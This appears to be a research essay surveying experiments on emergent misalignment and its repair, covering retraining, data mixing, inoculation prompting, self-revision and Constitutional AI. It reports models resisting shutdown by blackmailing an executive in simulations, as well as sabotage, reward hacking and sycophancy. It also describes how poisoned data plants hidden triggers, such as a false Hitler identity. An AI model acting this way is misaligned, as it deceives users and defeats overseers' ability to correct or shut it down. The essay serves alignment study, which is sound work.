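In the original experiment, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues therefore distinguish misbehaviour that can appear with any prompt from conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. A repair might remove the general misbehaviour but leave the conditional kind.

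### Ten thousand good conversations

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. The users' messages came from a public collection of requests for help, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final answers.

They then asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 100 answers to each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. Incoherent answers and answers that were mostly code didn't count. They asked each question both by itself and with a harmless instruction that resembles the code data, to write the answer as a Python string.

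After retraining on 10,000 conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. In the model examined question by question, misaligned answers appeared on only two of the eight questions.

Three models answered eight questions 100 times each, giving at most 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers, compared with about one without the instruction. If the answers were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the ten or so answers come from only three models and cluster on a couple of questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. A few mistakes by the scoring model would also change the figure a lot.

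Still, some misalignment probably remains after retraining. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern after retraining, DeepSeek even after about 43,000 good conversations. Other coding cues also brought out misaligned answers, and the result held when the good conversations came from a different source.

The remaining misalignment is also very small compared with what was probably there before. GPT-4o models trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same instruction. If the retrained models started at about that level, retraining removed more than 98% of the misalignment triggered by the instruction. If it had corrected only the surface, the instruction should have brought back much more misalignment, because it recreates the setting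 in which the model learned to misbehave. An untested cue might still reveal more.

Far more misalignment remained after retraining in an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues cite. The models had become misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. In the hiring example, this would be a model that treats Ruth fairly whenever an employer asks for advice but still puts her last when it sorts applications by itself. The retraining may have done so little for agentic work because its good examples all looked like chats.

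### Mixing in good data from the start

Developers could instead mix the good conversations with the bad examples, so that the model gets the correction at the same time as the fault. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with shares of insecure code from 0% to 100%. In mixes with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions. With the coding instruction, the rate was 22.3% at a 20% share of insecure code and 25.0% at a 90% share. GPT-4.1's rates at the same shares were higher, at 31.2% and 43.3%. Even at a 5% share, the instruction brought out some misalignment.

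Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers when the cue was present. On some questions, a smaller share of insecure code produced more misaligned answers.

Wang and colleagues found matching evidence inside the model when they mixed good and bad examples of the same kind, either code or health advice. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona direction was already substantially more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. They don't report this measurement for repaired models in their main text, though it would be a good way to check whether a repair corrected the source of the misalignment.

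The choice of good data may matter. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that the best defence it tested was to interleave safe examples to which an aligned model assigns a much higher probability than a misaligned one does. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of mixing, so it could hide misalignment in the same way.

The later repair therefore left much less misalignment than mixing did, 0.41% against 22.3%. A fair comparison also depends on how much data each used. Dubiński and colleagues don't give the total size of their mixes, so the table shows two possibilities for the 20% mix: it contained either all 6,000 insecure examples or 6,000 examples in total.

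| Training of GPT-4o | Insecure examples | Good conversations | Good per insecure | Misaligned with coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then repair | 6,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.41% |
| 20% mix, all insecure examples | 6,000 | 24,000 | 4 | 22.3% |
| 20% mix, 6,000 in total | 1,200 | 4,800 | 4 | 22.3% |

Either way, the mix had more good conversations per bad example than the repair, yet it left over 50 times as much triggered misalignment. If the mix had only 6,000 examples, the repair used about twice as many good conversations, which could account for part of the gap. The order of training probably accounts for much of the rest. A mix keeps teaching the model to write insecure code until the last step, while a repair stops reinforcing that behaviour after the first stage. If lateness made a correction superficial, the repair should have done worse than the mix.

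### How clean data can create a trigger

Good data may sometimes make a hidden trigger stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer everything in German. Each request included the name Michael, but the lists contained no words. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

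They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of a trait is *a* + *b*, where the model ties *a* to the task (continuing a list) and *b* to the cue (the name). Every bad example contains both, so those examples only require that

a + b = 1.

Training can satisfy this with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, in which case the trait is tied to the task and doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Adding clean examples of the same task without the cue requires *a* = 0, which forces *b* = 1. The name alone can then bring out the trait on any topic.

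This fits the poisoned fish recipes described earlier, where the main difference between the harmless recipes and the harmful ones was that the harmless ones contained no fish. It fits the insecure-code mixes less well. Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when clean and bad examples closely matched in task and format, and unrelated instructions alone didn't produce it. The good conversations in the code experiment had little to do with programming. Training on insecure code alone also causes broad misalignment, while training on the number lists alone had no visible effect.

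### Explaining the bad behaviour away

In inoculation prompting, developers precede bad training examples with an instruction that requests the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If "You are a malicious, evil assistant" appears above every piece of insecure code, the instruction can explain the flaws, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models, after MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

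Dubiński and colleagues studied what remains after inoculation, using a dataset that gives a model a false identity. The dataset mixes 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions require answers in the same unusual format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset behave normally until a question requires that format. When asked for their name in that format, they say Hitler 31% of the time.

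The researchers trained ten other models on the same data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of them gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers, even in the trigger format. Inoculation clearly failed in one of the ten, which the researchers left out of the later results. The other nine gave the name Hitler almost every time when the prompt included both the training instruction and the trigger format.

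The instruction doesn't mention Hitler, and in the models trained without inoculation it reduced the rate to zero. So inoculation had turned the instruction into a trigger, one far more reliable than the format alone. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also worked as a trigger in some models. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was zero in some models and 90% in others, though they differed only in their random training seed.

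For misaligned answers to the eight questions, the effect was much weaker. The rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the training instruction was restored. A second instruction, about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might, produced a narrower trigger, which only close paraphrases could activate. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns more generally, based on seven other set-ups, that a trait can seem to have disappeared just because the test prompt differs from the training prompt.

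Educational framing has a similar weakness. When users had requested the insecure code for a class, GPT-4.1 passed the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a classroom explanation, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Inoculation acts while the model is learning the bad behaviour, rather than afterwards. It can still leave a strong tendency towards that behaviour when a trigger is present, so acting early doesn't guarantee a deeper correction.

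### The model's own answers and its reasoning

The training answers in these experiments usually came from another model or a ready-made dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from answers it wrote itself (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having a model write the bad answers under the inoculating instruction and then training it on them. For the trivia data, they first discarded every answer that met an arbitrary condition, such as containing a word that begins with "a", because otherwise the model would have had almost nothing to learn from its own text.

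These are the rates of misaligned answers when the training instruction, or a similar educational framing, returned:

| Model and bad data | Another model's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
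| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

Training on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 in all three cases and removed the triggered misalignment in two of them, at least under the cue the researchers tried. It did little for Qwen here, but with a stricter rule for discarding answers, Qwen's rate fell from 11.5% to 2.3%. One possible reason is that the model's own answers already seem likely under the instruction, so training has less to change.

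Including written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek. Its rate dropped from 18.4% to 3.1% after training on another model's answers with their reasoning, and to 6.3% after training on the same answers without it. Most of the drop therefore came from other differences in the data, perhaps the format. Reasoning didn't help Qwen, whose rate was 17.0%.

Some newer methods try to stop the bad behaviour from appearing under unrelated prompts, or make its trigger harder to reach. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) inoculated only the bad examples and repeated a small set of clean ones under many different prompts. This reduced the bad behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six of their set-ups, but the models still produced it on request. When they also replaced some of the bad answers under the inoculating instruction with clean ones,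 the behaviour on request fell roughly in proportion, so replacing half the answers about halved it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English label in the instruction with a newly trained token that users can't type. Typing the English label into a prompt produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after an earlier method, and at most 8% of the time after this one. The paper contrasts its approach, which hides the trait, with one that deletes it. A related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses a new token at an earlier stage, still left a trigger. Mentioning a quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that using synthetic documents as advance protection also failed to inoculate models against misalignment from reward hacking.

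### Repairs with a few dozen examples

Other researchers have repaired misaligned models much faster. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers to their 44 questions fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training the model instead on a similar number of correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

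The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues infer that good examples from the original domain come closer to reversing the bad training, while good examples from other domains mainly suppress its spread. Their main text reports no test that puts ordinary questions into a coding format, so neither repair has passed the kind of test that revealed the misalignment remaining after 10,000 conversations. Secure code might well do better on that test than the conversations did, because it covers the setting that triggers the misalignment.

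Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found an even faster repair. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers fell sharply after forty safe examples, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. That would have been remarkable, since a behaviour that was only suppressed should return quickly under such training.

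But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested the model on only eight ordinary questions and didn't look for hidden triggers. Their result is a reason to distrust very quick repairs, but it doesn't explain away the repair reported by Wang and colleagues, who used other data and a different model.

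*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions several more ways to realign such models quickly. But not all later training helps. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) further trained misaligned models on answers chosen for consistency. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs, but all the methods more often increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

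*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to have fixed such a model should show that the disposition is gone and not just suppressed. In its experiments, a defence that edited the model's weights worked under ordinary prompts, but broad misalignment returned under a prompt similar to an inoculating instruction. The obvious check for the quick repairs would be to repeat the standard questions in the format of the bad training data.

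## Asking a model to revise its own answer

All of these repairs changed the model's weights. Critique and revision changes only the text the model reads. The model writes a draft, critiques it when instructed to, and then writes a new draft, and this cycle can repeat.

Suppose the draft about the two applicants reads, "Interview Tom. Ruth may struggle to keep up," and the instruction is to be fair to older workers. One possible critique is that the remark about Ruth is disrespectful. The model then writes a new draft saying that both candidates are strong but Tom is the closer fit. Another possible critique is that the draft prefers Tom only because of a guess about Ruth's age, even though the CVs list the same qualifications. After that critique, the model recommends interviewing both.

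### The superficial hypothesis

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model's moral revisions are superficial. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model without safety training. They gave it a general goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, but didn't point out any particular fault in its answers.

Two of the three test sets are multiple choice. In Winogender, the model picks a pronoun for someone in a sentence about, for example, a nurse. In BBQ, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so any definite answer relies on a stereotype about age, religion or another trait. In the third set, RealToxicity, the model is asked to write text without toxic language.

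Liu and colleagues measured what they call immorality in the model's internal states by comparing those states with a reference. The reference for toxicity came from a classifier trained on labelled comments, and the reference for bias was the internal states produced by ten biased sentences.

The instructions improved the answers on all three sets, but the internal states barely changed. On toxic text, the measure ranged from about 1.03 at worst to 0.98 at best, on a scale from 0 to 2. The attention heads, which carry information between token positions, became less biased or toxic over the rounds. The feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the model's store of knowledge, were more biased by the second round of the multiple-choice tests than without any instruction, and on toxic text they ended only slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model finds a shortcut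 to an acceptable answer and keeps the stereotype.

They also read the model's revisions for 300 toxic-text prompts and found that in 87% of cases it tended to keep what it had written and add something harmless. One text reports that the footballer Hope Solo was suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The later versions repeat the insult and add that many people found it insensitive. An automatic rater scores the whole text, so the added sentences may lower the toxicity score even though the insult remains.

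The evidence from the internal states is weaker. When the instruction contained the correct answer, the share of correct answers rose from about 64% to 100%, yet the states still resembled the biased sentences. A stereotype is very unlikely to have decided those answers. The measure may partly reflect the topic, since a sentence that rejects a stereotype about older workers shares most of its words with one that asserts it.

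### Why repeated revision settles down

In a follow-up, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked why revision helps at all if it is superficial. They used Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Performance improved with repeated revision, then levelled off after about six rounds for toxic text and usually after one for multiple-choice questions.

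The model read the first instruction with the original question, before it had given any answer, so that one round was not really a revision. On the multiple-choice questions about bias, the whole gain therefore came from that early instruction and none from the later ones.

The researchers attribute the levelling off to falling uncertainty. For free text, they sampled several answers to the same request and measured uncertainty by how much the meanings differed, so five paraphrases of one answer would indicate low uncertainty. In their account, the repeated instruction activates a moral concept in the model's internal states, which narrows the range of likely answers until the text stops changing. In 83% of test cases, the change in the concept between two rounds predicted whether uncertainty would fall. This is a correlation, and the repeated instruction could be causing both changes. A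 model can also settle on a text that still contains the insult.

Another experiment included an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8. The internal states moved sharply towards toxicity each time, whatever the earlier instructions had been. One contrary instruction was enough to undo the effect of the moral instructions, so they had not created a new commitment.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

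Models sometimes start revising an answer without being asked. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied this by steering models towards an irrelevant topic while they answered 38 requests for explanations. The steering continued for the whole answer, so the source of the error was known and always present.

Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

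Such restarts were uncommon, but an instruction to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic made them much more frequent:

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Answers with a restart | Answers with a restart that helped | Share of restarts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Told to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The instruction led to more attempts, but each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers without the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues then trained one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of answers that go off topic and recover. It learned to restart more often, but again the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

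Another experiment suggests why. The same 70B model, now without steering, received the off-topic openings that steering had produced. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison with steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. So reading the bad text can be enough to set off a correction, but the correction works much better once the cause of the error is gone.

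This supports part of the argument against late correction, since a persistent internal push made corrections worse. But about half of the corrections still improved the answer despite that push, which limits the argument. The push was toward an irrelevant topic, though, and a real preference for Tom might resist correction more consistently than a distraction does.

### Second thoughts in reasoning tasks

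Reasoning models often check their work as they write, but most of these checks leave the answer unchanged. In eight reasoning models, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections after a first candidate answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This is partly because a correct first answer leaves nothing to fix, but *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full reasoning often reproduces a wrong answer the model would have given immediately.

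A model's certainty may matter more than when it reconsiders its answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analysed more than a million reasoning traces and found that spontaneous changes of approach were rare and seldom improved accuracy. However, triggering a change when the model was uncertain reliably improved accuracy.

It also matters whether the model can check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without any outside feedback. One task, called SAT, is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. The table compares it with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The figures are shares of all questions:

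| Model | SAT: wrong to right | SAT: right to wrong | BBEH: wrong to right | BBEH: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7% | 3.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 0% | 4% | 2.93% |

On SAT, revision corrected many wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong. On BBEH, two models lost slightly more right answers than they gained. Across the BBEH problem types, the gain from revision was larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although language models rated how easy they were to check.

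A model that tests its SAT solution gets information it didn't have when it wrote the draft, so new information doesn't have to come from outside. However, Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, not with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from having two tries.

### Attachment to the model's own draft

Giving a first answer can make a model harder to persuade. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and let it choose again. The model could see its first answer in half the trials, and "xx" replaced that answer in the rest.

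When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model switched in 85% of cases if that answer was hidden but only 39.2% if it was visible. This comes close to isolating the effect of lateness, since only the visibility of the first answer differed. The effect vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. In an easy task where they replaced the model's answer with an obviously wrong one, the model usually changed it, so simple copying doesn't explain the effect.

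Part of the resistance therefore came from the visible text and its label. Deleting a visible answer removed much of the model's commitment to it, whereas the argument against late correction treats the text as the surface and places the commitment behind it. Contrary advice also changed more than the wording. It lowered the model's measured confidence in its first choice by about 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with neutral advice.

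Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect with mistakes. He put the same wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 0.65, or 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, although the word doesn't identify what is wrong. The models had the knowledge to fix these errors and needed only a cue to use it. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

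Planted errors probably make self-correction look easier than it is. When Tsui presented models' own naturally occurring errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A cue and a change of label weren't enough for the models to catch the rest, perhaps because they didn't know the answer.

Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contain corrections. Before training, the model's blind spot on school mathematics was 0.971, so it recovered from at most 3% of its own planted errors. After training, it recovered from 36%. When McKenzie and colleagues trained the same model, it tried to correct itself more often, but its success rate did not improve. The two studies used different training data and different tests. Tsui's errors were only in the text, while the steering in McKenzie and colleagues' test kept pushing the model off topic.

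### What outside feedback adds

When a model can't find an error by itself, an outside source has to supply the missing information. Studies cited in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) show that models often fail to locate an error they could fix if told where it was.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied how much information the feedback gave the model. After each wrong answer, Llama models received either a bare statement that the answer was wrong or an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer but didn't reveal it. Both conditions allowed up to ten rounds. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than with bare statements. Both kinds of feedback came equally late, so the difference must come from their content.

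Even so, the best models in that study stayed 15% to 25% below the AIME score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options after being told those options were wrong, which is the kind of resistance we would expect if they were committed to those answers.

A placebo test shows what feedback contributes in programming. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 combinations of a task and a very small model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each model then tried again under several conditions:

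| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic filler notes | 11 |
| Its failed program and real test results | 26 |

Seeing the failed program made success less likely, and the test results only offset that effect. For these models, discarding the draft worked as well as revising it with good feedback. Real test results helped more than filler, but this advantage reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be robust.

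The strongest recent models use precise feedback far better. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, Qwen3 1.7B met all the requirements in 17.4% of cases on average, Claude Opus 5 in 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 99.8%. These figures include first drafts that needed no revision, and correcting a word count is much simpler than repairing a mathematical argument.

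Revision can repair arguments too. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model check each proof step by step in a separate role, where it was told to report errors and gaps but not fix them. The proof then went back for revision. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), this approach reached gold-medal level with publicly available models. Replacing an invalid step with a valid one changes the substance of an answer, so late revision can improve more than the wording. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake in its next proof.

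Models also act on false information. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, contrary advice from an invented adviser moved Gemma's confidence more than twice as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of six fields in which AI agents damaged correct work after someone told them it was faulty. A substantive revision may therefore make an answer worse.

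Unlike a hiring recommendation, a proof or a program is right or wrong regardless of who reads it. The closest Ruth could come to that kind of check would be to swap the ages on the two CVs, ask again, and show the model if its recommendation switched to the applicant now listed as younger. That would give it specific evidence about its own judgment, which a general request to be fair doesn't. Liu and colleagues left open whether moral revisions remain superficial when the feedback comes from outside the model.

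## Training a model on revised answers

If developers use a revision once and then discard it, it helps only with that request. They can instead fine-tune a model on the original request paired with the revised answer, leaving out the draft and the critique. Although the correction came too late for the draft, it comes before every answer the model writes after training.

To see why they leave out the critique, let *x* be the request, *d* the draft, *c* the critique and *y* the revision. The model wrote *y* with *x*, *d* and *c* all in view. Training then lowers

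L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of the revision, so the same text becomes likely when the model sees only the request. Suppose the revision recommends interviewing "both" applicants. With the critique in view, the model gave that word a probability of 0.8, but with only the employer's request it gives it 0.1. By the 1 − p rule from the refusal experiments, the push on that word is 0.9. It would be only 0.2 if the critique stayed in the example, and the model might learn to be fair only after reading a critique, which no later employer will supply.

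The result depends on what the revision changed. If the revision removed the remark about Ruth but still recommended Tom, training on it teaches the model both to be courteous and to prefer Tom.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used training on revised answers as the first half of a method for training a harmless assistant without human ratings of harm. Their models are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, trains a Mistral model on requests paired with revised answers.

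Bai and colleagues started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it requests meant to provoke bad answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They told it to remove the harmful content, and it wrote a new answer advising against the idea. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times for each request, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random.

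The researchers collected revisions for 182,831 such requests and fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four rounds. They also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The drafts had therefore been written by a different model from the one trained on the revisions, so the experiment tests a way to train a new assistant and provides less evidence about repairing an existing one.

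The second half of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but with a model in place of the people who rate harm. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model picked the better one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward.

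To test repeated revision, the researchers scored the drafts and revisions with preference models trained on human judgments. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers also read the texts and found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. In one example, the draft gave tips for stealing from a grocery store, and the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In its second critique, the model wrote that this answer was perfect. In its fourth, it wrote that the talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the request had nothing to do with children. The preference models were also less reliable at high scores, so the later rounds may have helped less than the scores suggest.

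Some models revised their drafts without writing a critique first. Writing one helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. For large models, the instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough to produce a better revision.

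Crowdworkers then talked to the models and compared their answers. They judged the model fine-tuned on revisions more harmless than the purely helpful model, but less harmless than one trained with human feedback on harm. After reinforcement learning, the revision-trained model was more harmless than both. But too much of this training produced stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

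Training on revisions can also fail if the revisions are poor. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B. Harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%, but the model's output degraded. The paper attributes this to training a small model on revisions that weren't good enough, and suggests having a stronger model check the revisions before training.

### Good actions and good reasons

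All of these tests judge what a model writes in a chat. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* instead describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model handles a company's email. It learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later work on the problem.

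In the full account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in training. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The limited success of MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat-only retraining, described earlier, also fits.

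The researchers then tried to correct Sonnet 4 by fine-tuning. They tested it on three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the fine-tuning, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, and a language model had removed any in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on them lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%, two-thirds of its original level, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very close to the test.

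For the next set, the researchers had the model write its answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt (the text a model reads before the conversation starts), then removed the instruction before training. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers again kept only transcripts with good behaviour. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Anthropic's short account describes this as rewriting the responses, but in the full account the instruction was already there when the model first wrote them.

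| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with rewritten answers | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their sample transcripts support this, but the difference is one of degree. A model trained without the extra instruction still gives a reason when it declines a chance to sabotage a rival system, saying that doing so "would compromise my integrity". With the instruction, a model in a similar position explains that changing performance data would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object. The instruction may have improved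 the actions as well as the explanations. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, because the results were similar when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation prompting. They placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers and kept it there during training, which reduced misbehaviour further. The model presumably learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged misbehaviour.

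### Advice to people in a dilemma

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The existing limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks what caused that failure, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse.

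The researchers built this set in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed and improved that message.
5. It answered under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer.

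The last step is to critique and revise a finished answer, as in Constitutional AI. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of runs with this step and 19% without it, which is barely better than the 22% before training. Leaving out the step that improves the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

It isn't clear why the final rewrite mattered so much. The first answers were already written under an instruction that included part of the constitution, so access to the principles can't fully explain the effect. A similar instruction had also been enough to bring the rate down to 3% with the test-like dilemmas. Perhaps a model giving advice to someone else tends to leave its principles unstated unless the answer is rewritten, but the experiment doesn't test this.

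Training on the advice set matched the results of training on a set 28 times larger, although the advice set contained no tool use and no threat to the AI. The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader group of tests in which another model looks for bad behaviour.

### A counterexample to "only"

This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that late correction can only change the surface. The model had finished each answer before the rewrite, so the correction was late by any definition. The honeypots were very different from the training conversations, because the trained model had no draft to revise, no constitution to consult and no user asking for advice. It had to act, and it almost always acted well. If the correction had changed only the surface, the old tendency would have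 been visible in such a different test.

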